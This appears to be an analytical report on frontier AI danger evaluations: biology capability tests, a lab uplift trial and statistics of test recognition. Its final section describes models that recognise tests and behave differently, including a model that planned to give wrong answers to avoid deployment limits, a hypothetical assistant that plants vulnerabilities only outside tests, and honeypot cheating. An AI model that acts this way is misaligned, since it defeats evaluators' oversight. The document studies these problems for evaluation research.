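The automated CB-1 tests include two long virology tasks, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. On a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. It fell far short of the benchmark on the remaining test, which measures whether a model can get past the safety screening that DNA manufacturers use.

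It is hard to see what scores would have led Anthropic to withdraw the CB-1 label. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had scored 0.77 on one of the long tasks, below the benchmark and below an earlier model. Anthropic did not treat the drop as meaningful because, it said, Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that the scoring rewards. That explanation is plausible, but it means that even a reassuringly low score made no difference.

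After presenting the CB-1 results for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that they support its assessment when "taken alongside the broader evaluation portfolio". This is the closest it comes in these cards to treating agreement between tests as extra evidence, but it isn't very close, because the portfolio includes quite different kinds of test and Anthropic never claims that the similar ones count as separate evidence.

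Anthropic built the two automated CB-2 tasks with Dyno Therapeutics. In one, a model designs biological sequences and predicts how they will perform. 57 people from the top of the US job market in that field have also taken it. In the other, a model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus will still assemble properly. Anthropic calls each task an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". If the skill a task tests really is necessary, a model that fails is very unlikely to be CB-2, but passing does not establish that a model is CB-2.

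A test like that is worth running when the model could realistically fail. But Anthropic had already found that every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 beat the software baseline on the virus task, and Mythos 5 had done better than three quarters of the human participants on the other. Mythos 5.1 was almost certain to pass, so both tasks were largely redundant for the CB-2 verdict.

### Expert ratings and the case against CB-2

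The red teamers used the model to develop attack scenarios, then rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, and a 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic reports a median of 2 from the biologists, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but another gave it a 0. Biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower.

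Anthropic cites four weaknesses against CB-2:

- The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design however people prompted it.
- It had poor strategic judgment, building on whatever plan a user proposed and playing down obstacles until someone challenged it.
- It sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of published research.
- It gave overconfident estimates and drew up plans that ignored stated limits on staff or laboratory space.

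All of this evidence comes from people working with the model. The automated tasks measure other skills, so high scores on them don't contradict the verdict or do much to support it.

No expert gave a rating of 4, which is a null result. Suppose each expert would give a 4 to a model that had crossed the threshold 30% of the time, and would never give one to a model that hadn't. Lower ratings from three independent experts would then divide the odds that the model is CB-2 by about 3, and lower ratings from ten would divide them by about 35. Nobody knows the real rate, because nobody has a model known to be CB-2. As a kind of positive control, Anthropic could estimate the rate by having a world-leading human specialist answer red teamers through the same chat window, without telling them, and asking them to rate the help they got.

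Adding raters reduces only the errors that raters don't share. The participants mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses it cites are somewhat worse in that version, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. If so, a hundred red teamers using that version would all be rating a weaker model than the one Anthropic released. A few experts using the released version on harmless problems that need the same kind of judgment would probably add more information.

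Raters assess only written plans, however many raters there are. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it could not test whether the biological designs produced in its evaluations would work.

### The tabletop exercise

The exercise comes closest to testing the CB-2 hypothesis directly. Each team pairs a biologist with an expert in using language models and has 16 hours to solve a research problem. In June and September, the problem was to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Independent experts graded the plans. Only some of the biologists specialised in plant disease, so the exercise tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise.

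In June, two of the three generalist teams using Mythos 5 beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic called this the strongest sign of CB-2 capabilities from any single evaluation. It still decided that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but said the model was near the border and the judgment was much less clear than for previous models.

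The suite did affect the safeguards. Anthropic thought the model might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, so it added filters to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biological research. An evaluation can therefore be worth running even if it doesn't change the formal verdict.

When Anthropic repeated the task with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

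The June and September rankings included too few teams to show whether specialists still have an advantage. If all six teams in June had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. In September, even a ranking with both specialist teams on top would have happened by chance one time in ten.

The cards also don't describe any teams that worked without the model. Anthropic concluded from the June result that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge, but nobody measured how large that difference would have been without the model. Seven of nine participants in September said they could not have completed the task without the model, but this is weaker evidence than watching some of them try. Anthropic would probably learn more from two specialists and two generalists working without AI than from four extra teams working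 with it.

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described one model with two sets of safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the tabletop results from the model's system card. The problems were new, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. A specialist team wrote the highest-rated report, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These estimates can't be compared with the 72.5 days in June because the task was different.

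Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was not CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what higher number would have met the threshold. This is a fair question, because if Anthropic wrote down before each exercise which results would change its verdict, readers could check whether it had followed its own criteria.

### Leaving out expensive tests

For some models that do not advance the frontier, Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials and other demanding work because they are "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment". An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. This is an informal value-of-information rule. Let $q$ be the chance that the trial would change the assessment, $B$ the loss avoided if it did, and $c$ the cost of the trial. The trial is worth running if

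$$qB>c$$

The rule is sound if $q$ is right. Suppose a trial costs 1 and avoiding a mistake saves 100. A laboratory that puts $q$ at 0.5% expects the trial to save only 0.5, so it skips it. If $q$ is really 5%, the trial would have saved 5 on average, and skipping it loses 4 on average. The laboratory won't find out that its estimate was too low, because it never ran the trial.

Anthropic followed this approach for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It ran no expert red teaming, uplift trials or other tests with human participants, reasoning that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5. The automated tests gave little support for that assumption, because Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 overall and slightly better on some tests.

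Anthropic ranked Opus 5 lower because of a small additional experiment, in which a model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan and carry out a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 had two attempts at different settings. It produced 17 unranked designs in one, but got stuck checking its own work in the other and produced none.

This was a good extra test because it was long and open-ended, while the automated tasks were narrow. But it was very small, with only three attempts. If the two models were equally good and exactly one attempt succeeded, it would have been Mythos 5's a third of the time. Anthropic notes that it has not run such experiments at scale.

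The omission also came only weeks after Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 near the border of CB-2. Opus 5 had similar scores, so it was probably near the border too, where further evidence had the best chance of changing the decision. The decision mattered because Anthropic released Opus 5 with the same level of protection as the weaker Opus 4.8, without the wider biology restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the company applied the wider restrictions to that model even though it judged it to be below CB-2 as well.

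A laboratory can check its estimate of $q$ by occasionally running a trial that the rule says to skip, preferably on models picked at random. This is slow, because if the true chance of a surprise is 5%, ten such trials would have only a 40% chance of producing at least one. A quicker check is to compare automated scores with the results of human-run tests on models given both, to see how well the scores predicted the results.

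In two recent cases, Anthropic's automated tests made a newer model look stronger relative to Mythos 5 than other evidence did. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on the automated tests but did much worse on the protein project. Mythos 5.1 made modest gains on the automated tests, but biologists who had used both models saw no improvement over Mythos 5. Overestimating a model's abilities is safer than underestimating them, but two cases are too few to rule out that the tests could also underestimate them.

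### Saturated and retired tests

Anthropic has stopped relying on some tests for several reasons. For example, it dropped CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, from the Opus 5 evaluations because the best models can get maximum or near-maximum scores on it.

Anthropic designed its tests of AI research ability so that a model that failed them could be assumed to lack the abilities needed to speed up AI research greatly. Opus 5 passed the human thresholds on all but two of the tests, so they no longer provide evidence that the model is below Anthropic's risk threshold. Anthropic did not run them on Mythos 5.1. Its verdict on that model rests mainly on how the model performs in the company's daily work and on measures of research speed that the company keeps partly secret. This evidence may be more relevant than the old tests, but outsiders can't reproduce it.

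Anthropic plans to retire the DNA-screening test because its scoring may reject valid approaches and accept designs that would not work. The results also look erratic: Opus 5 succeeded for seven of ten targets, Mythos 5 for two and Mythos 5.1 for one. An algorithm that favours tests with unpredictable results might choose this one, much as Smola's entropy objective favoured a contaminated benchmark.

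Recent Claude models score between 0.45 and 0.59 on the virology questions with images, all at least twice the expert average that Anthropic uses as its benchmark. The test isn't saturated in the usual sense and can still distinguish between models, but it no longer helps determine whether a model performs as well as experts.

Changing how a test is scored can sometimes make it informative again. Anthropic found that its original scores on the sequence-design task no longer separated its best models well. It now also reports the median quality of a model's designs and how well the model predicts the top 5% of sequences, and these measures show differences that the original scores did not.

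A developer can also discount a result after seeing it. On a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and uses simulated people. Both are good reasons, but Anthropic could have known at least the second before running the test. If Anthropic was always going to discount a high score, the test could only have provided reassurance.

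### Other developers and the EU code

ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policy documents, reports that OpenAI also generally uses its tests of GPT-5.5 to assess GPT-5.5 Pro, and evaluates the Pro version separately only where it thinks the difference could materially affect risk. This is close to Anthropic's omission rule, and it carries the same danger if OpenAI is wrong about which differences matter.

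OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, starts with automated tests that are cheap to repeat. A score above a set level can lead to "deep dives" such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold, intended to give notice before a model reaches a dangerous level. Both plans save money in the same way as running quiz B only after a positive on quiz A. They are safe only if the cheap tests rarely miss a dangerous model, because nobody runs the second stage after a miss at the first.

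Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to state-of-the-art evaluations of the most serious risks. The code's listed methods include question sets, benchmarks, red teaming and studies of human uplift. Signatories must also do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and must bring in independent outside evaluators, except for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. These commitments push developers towards a mixture of methods but don't require them to show that each test adds something to the others.

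### The case for many similar tests

Similar tests are still useful, most obviously for reducing noise, which is why Anthropic gives each model eight attempts at the sequence-design task. Its tabletop exercise had too few teams to give a stable result, and the order of specialists and generalists changed between June and September. More teams would help, but many would be needed. If a specialist team would beat a generalist team 70% of the time, a standard formula for ranked data gives about 65 teams for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Splitting the exercise into several shorter problems might be more practical. Repetition is most needed in the human-run tests, where Anthropic has the fewest results, and another automated virology test would not help with that.

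Running the same tests on every model also makes trends visible. Nobody would have noticed the reversal in the tabletop exercise if Anthropic had changed the task in September. This is a good reason to keep some old tests unchanged after they stop affecting verdicts. When Anthropic updated the virology questions to suit newer models, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. Between July and September, Anthropic also changed its definition of "high concern" on the DNA-screening test, from getting past every screening method for one target to meeting every criterion for all ten targets on all methods. A small set of tests run the same way each time would show trends better than a large set that keeps changing.

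Another argument is that nobody can list every route to a weapon in advance, so running many tests gives more chances to find one the designers missed. This supports varied tests more than a large number of similar ones. In an uplift trial for Mythos 5, Anthropic had five teams develop catastrophic scenarios, and all five settled on the same broad class of agent, so they covered much less ground than five teams could have. Teams would be more likely to find something new if they had different backgrounds or were told to avoid routes that earlier teams had explored.

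Several tests are also harder to game than one, at least if the developer cannot prepare for all of them. Training a model on public virology questions could raise its score on every similar public test. One test built on unpublished data, such as Dyno's sequences, therefore gives more protection than several public ones. A private version of a public test also helps, because a large gap between the two scores suggests that the model has seen the public questions. None of these measures protects against a model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently.

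Developers can also game a suite by choosing which tests to run, and this risk is the strongest argument for a large fixed suite. Choosing tests by their expected information requires judgment, and a company that wants to release a model has a motive to judge an inconvenient test uninformative. A fixed list removes that discretion, but the company must then keep running tests that can't affect its decisions, possibly in place of ones that could. A short mandatory list could limit the discretion with fewer wasted tests, especially if the developer had to publish its reasons for omitting any other test before it saw the automated results.

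Finally, an independent group that repeats a developer's tests can catch mistakes in how the developer ran them. In June, Anthropic revised some of its scores for Opus 4.8 after discovering tool errors in the original runs. The changes were very minor, but a different error might have had a larger effect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and Frontier Design, which ran the tabletop exercise for Mythos 5.1, among the outside groups that tested Opus 5.5 before release. An outside group that repeats a test exactly will also repeat any flaw in its design, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers all faced the difficulties of the same problem. For CB-2, the expert red teaming is the most valuable test to replicate because the verdict depends on it most. A new group would add more information if it recruited its own experts, wrote its own rating scale and used the released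 version of the model.

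## A randomised laboratory trial compared with virology question sets

Question sets and ratings of written plans, such as Anthropic's, do not show whether people could do the practical work. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested this by having beginners do laboratory work, some with AI help and some without. By then, models were beating specialists on virology questions, and many experts expected AI to help the beginners a lot.

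### What the question sets found

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which need images. The questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but exclude explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore treats VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

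Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones. Random guessing would succeed at most about one time in 16. Experts scored 21.6% with 15 to 30 minutes per question. They could look things up but couldn't ask an AI model or a colleague.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on these questions, and about the same on an updated version that is harder to pass by using shortcuts, according to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. SecureBio ran five question sets of this general kind, and the model far exceeded the expert baselines on all of them. A sixth set would very probably have given the same result. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and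 colleagues, 2026) finds that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although a harder group still separates models.

All of those scores come from models working alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience questions and computer-based problems from eight test sets, including VCT. With AI, these novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the expert baseline on three of the four sets that had one. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

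### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports Active Site's trial of 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had used at most ten people.

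Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with can't replicate by itself. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Hong and colleagues' preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it achieved this.

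| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant. The difference on cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

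Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. After seeing the results, they fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

### Why question scores and laboratory success differ

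Zhang and colleagues' novices used much the same generation of models as Active Site's, so the models are unlikely to explain the contrast. One difference is that experts write VCT's questions, using precise technical language and including the relevant details. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter, what to ask next or whether the answer is wrong. For example, most VCT questions need an image, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one.

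The usual explanation is tacit skill, know-how that comes from practice and is hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do things. But cell culture was supposed to depend heavily on tacit skill, and more than half of the internet group managed it. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience for protection.

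Bad advice was another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. Participants in the cloning task first had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41%, rather than the 21% calculated from all 56.

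If all 60 people who requested materials had started from a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. The 32% estimate is probably too high, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that a better model could have raised the success rate without improving anyone's manual skills.

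The trial also has gaps. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, so their work was easier than a real attacker's would be. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and more practice at using AI. METR (2026), a post by one of the people who ran the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

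### One more question set or the trial

Suppose the question sets have led an evaluator to give a probability of 80% to the danger hypothesis that mid-2025 models triple a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, and 20% to the alternative that the models make no difference. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures.

Suppose also that one more question set would be positive 99% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 95% of the time if it is false. Both figures are high because models that have beaten experts on several sets will probably do so again. For the trial, a positive result means a statistically significant benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 73% chance of detecting a benefit that tripled the odds of success, given how few people succeeded without AI. We set the chance of a false positive at 5%. All these figures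 except the 73% are assumptions for illustration.

| | One more question set | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a positive | 1.04 | 14.6 |
| Likelihood ratio of a negative | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Chance of a positive | 98% | 59% |
| Probability of danger after a positive | 81% | 98% |
| Probability of danger after a negative | 44% | 53% |
| Expected information, in bits | 0.008 | 0.24 |

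The trial provides about 30 times as much information as the question set. A negative result on the question set would be slightly stronger evidence than a negative trial, but the evaluator puts the chance of that result below 2%.

The comparison depends heavily on the 95%. If the next question set had only a 50% chance of a positive result when the models make no difference, it would supply 0.23 bits, almost as much as the trial. An evaluator who wants to write another question set should therefore explain why it could give a different result from the existing ones.

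There is some direct evidence that people could not predict the trial's result from what they already knew. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for forecasts. The median forecast for completing all the core tasks was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, at 30% and 40%.

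Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. A modest change makes sense because that risk depends on much more than what novices can do in a laboratory.

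### Two readings of the result

Readers could take the main result as evidence that AI gave little help, or as a sign that the trial was too small to tell. Which interpretation fits depends on how much help they have in mind.

Nine people completed the core tasks, four of them in the AI group. The chance of exactly that split is 25% if AI made no difference and 4% if AI tripled the odds of success. The likelihood ratio is 0.16, which is stronger evidence against a tripling than the 0.28 from knowing only that the result was not significant, because the AI group did slightly worse than the other group.

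| Suppose AI multiplies the odds of success by | Success rate with AI, if 6.6% without | Likelihood ratio of the actual result | Probability of that effect, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.68 | 73% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.42 | 63% |
| 3 | 17% | 0.16 | 39% |

Each row compares one size of effect with no effect. The result is fairly good evidence against a tripling and weak evidence against much smaller effects. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly notes that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

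The trial was large enough for the success rates its designers expected, but the tasks turned out to be harder. They expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the rates they found, a standard formula gives about 150 people per group to detect a tripling of the odds of success and about 440 to detect a doubling. Scoring how far each participant gets would probably be cheaper than recruiting that many people, although progress through the early steps is a less direct measure of danger.

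The figures in the table also depend on the danger hypothesis being about people like the participants. Suppose it is instead about people with more practice at using AI, and there is an even chance that the participants' inexperience would have hidden a real tripling. The likelihood ratio then rises from 0.16 to 0.58, and the probability of danger falls only from 80% to 70%.

The evaluator should keep the safeguards on under any of these figures, because even 39% is well above the 20% chance of danger above which safeguards were worthwhile in the first section's example. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. An evaluator who had started at 30% would have ended at about 7%, below the 20% threshold, so the same trial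 could have changed their decision.

### Cost, delay and newer models

METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million and VCT $0.4 million. On the assumptions above, the trial would still supply about six times as much information per dollar as building another question set. Running an existing set on a new model is far cheaper than either, and much faster. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. The trial took four people more than a year, and developers launched four frontier models while it was running. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session.

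A negative result loses value quickly as models improve. Let $\Lambda$ be the likelihood ratio of the trial's result for the models it tested, and let $s$ be the chance that those models already gave serious help if today's models do. If older models are never more helpful than newer ones, the likelihood ratio for today's models is

$$\Lambda_{\text{new}}=s\Lambda+(1-s)$$

If $s$ is 0.3, the 0.16 becomes 0.75. An evaluator who gave an 80% chance that late-2026 models triple the odds would lower it only to 75% after seeing the 2025 result. A positive result would have remained much more informative, raising the probability to 95% under the same assumptions, because a newer model can presumably give any help that an older one could.

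Rodriguez and colleagues give a reason to think $s$ is fairly low. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that these models cope better with badly written prompts. How much novices would achieve with them is still a prediction, since nobody seems to have completed a repeat of the trial with 2026 models yet. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still discusses the 2025 trial alongside Zhang and colleagues' study, and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

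After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. If the repeat instead found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model between trials. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy. METR notes that the plan works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it would need the trial's result before publishing.

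## Tests that a model can recognise as tests

The laboratory trial measured what people could do with a model's help. Most danger evaluations instead observe the model itself, and evaluators infer from its behaviour in a test how it will behave in real use. That inference fails if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. Like the cars, a model could do this without being conscious or wanting anything.

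Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. This recognition may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity. Kovařík and colleagues describe an early example involving Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Documents in the test stated that a high biology score would prevent the model's deployment. In its reasoning, the model first planned to give some wrong answers, then remarked that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and it submitted correct answers. An evaluator who saw only the answers could not tell what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised the test.

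### The limit on behavioural evidence

Suppose that a share $w$ of dangerous models recognise every test and behave well in all of them. The other dangerous models pass each test with probability $q$, independently. The probability that a dangerous model passes $n$ tests is then

$$P(n\text{ passes}\mid\text{dangerous})=w+(1-w)\,q^n\;\ge\;w$$

More tests shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged.

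If 20% of dangerous models hide the danger on every test ($w=0.2$) and the rest pass each test independently with probability $q=0.5$, a dangerous model picked at random passes one test with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. An evaluator who treated ten tests as independent would calculate the probability of passing all ten as $0.6^{10}$, or 0.006. The actual probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × $0.5^{10}$, or 0.20. In the covariance model of software faults, the hiding models correspond to faults that every method misses.

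| Behavioural tests passed | Probability if dangerous | If the tests were independent | With one clean internal test added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.00004 | 0.10 |

The last column adds one test that examines the model's internal states and detects half of the hiding models. This lowers the 0.20 to 0.10, which no number of additional behavioural tests could do.

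Once models have passed ten behavioural tests, more than 99% of the dangerous ones still undetected are those that hide their danger, so a further test is useful mainly if it can detect them. If one model in ten was dangerous at the start, an eleventh behavioural test would add about 0.0002 bits of information, compared with 0.065 bits for the internal test.

The difference could also change a decision. In one version of the first section's example, missing a danger would do so much harm that safeguards were worth keeping whenever the probability of danger was above 1%. If the laboratory treats ten passes as independent, it lowers that probability from 10% to 0.07% and drops the safeguards. The correct figure is 2.2%, so it should keep them. The internal test lowers the probability to 1.1%, which is still just above the threshold.

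These figures assume that safe models pass every test, including the internal one. If the internal test wrongly flagged one safe model in ten, the likelihood ratio for a full set of clean results would rise only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.11. The assumption that the same models hide every time matters much more. If every dangerous model instead recognised a random 20% of tests and had the usual 50% chance of passing the others, it would still pass 60% of tests, but its probability of passing ten tests would be 0.006, the same as in the independent calculation. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether some models recognise all the tests that could expose them, which an average recognition rate does not show.

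The limit applies only to clean results. As Kovařík and colleagues note, a model that demonstrates an ability in a test has that ability, whether or not it recognised the test.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider a model that adapts to the testing. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and will plant security vulnerabilities. If a misaligned assistant planted them in a fixed 1% of tasks, including tests, finding none in the tests would lower the chance that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. If it could always tell tests from real use and planted them only in real use, finding none in the tests would provide no evidence about whether it is misaligned.

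If the assistant could not tell tests from real use, it would risk detection whenever it misbehaved. In the simplest version of the model, even an assistant with the best possible strategy would have only a 37% chance of escaping detection. It would then plant about 10 vulnerabilities on average, compared with 100 at the fixed rate, so realistic tests would reduce the harm even when they failed to catch the assistant.

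More tests may not help if real use contains signs that no test contains. An evaluator would then have to make real use look more like the tests, for example by restricting the tasks the company gives the AI. Kovařík and colleagues intend their theoretical models as illustrations and warn against applying the conclusions where the assumptions don't hold.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2

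Anthropic tries to measure evaluation awareness directly. In its automated behavioural audit, one model puts another through many simulated scenarios. The audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 investigations. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity then reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10.

A score of 1 means the investigator found no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the signs were weak or unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or higher means the internal readings connect the awareness to a particular choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post that quotes Mythos 5.2's system card.

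A model's written comments about being tested can differ from internal readings of its awareness. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 mentioned being tested about as often as earlier models, even though internal readings linked awareness to its choices in more than a third of transcripts. The number of comments can also change for reasons that have little to do with awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Mythos Preview, notes that the model made about 30% more such comments than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and changes in their wording.

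In November 2026, cheema criticised Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This seems right to me as a point about what the score measures, because a choice shaped by that awareness could be harmless or could hide a danger.

 

The 43% is the share of one model's transcripts in which awareness influenced some choice, while $w$ is the share of dangerous models that would hide in every test, so the first is not an estimate of the second. A model could point out that a scenario looks artificial and still behave as it would have otherwise. It could also recognise only the scenarios most likely to expose it, in which case 43% might be enough to hide a danger completely.

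To find out whether test awareness changes a model's behaviour, an experiment can run the same scenario with that awareness raised or lowered. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* does this for several models with public weights, by finding internal activity related to test awareness and then strengthening or weakening it. Comparing transcripts with high and low scores would not show whether awareness caused the behaviour, because extreme scenarios may be both easier to recognise and more likely to provoke bad behaviour.

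In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". It still judges it very unlikely that the models covered by the report have severe, undetected misalignment that is present in all contexts. It bases this judgment on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the covered models, and its alignment assessment.

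These grounds are more varied than a set of behavioural tests, but they are not fully independent. If earlier models also recognised their tests, Anthropic's experience with those models could be misleading in the same way as the current assessment. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is still low.

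### How much awareness changes behaviour

Evaluation awareness matters much less if models behave about the same with or without it, and some evidence suggests that they do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested this on a honeypot, a scenario that offers a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Adding a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%.

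For Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, the same line lowered the rate from 34% to 7%. The effect was modest in a model released in September and large in one released in November. The experiment covered only one honeypot and one change to the prompt, which peralice picked as the most telling from an earlier post. The work is very tentative, according to peralice.

Even so, Fable 5.2 did not hide its cheating completely. If runs are independent, an evaluator would need 8 of them to have a 95% chance of catching a model at least once if it cheats in 34% of runs, and 42 if it cheats in 7%. Evaluators need more runs when a model has this kind of awareness, but they can still detect the cheating.

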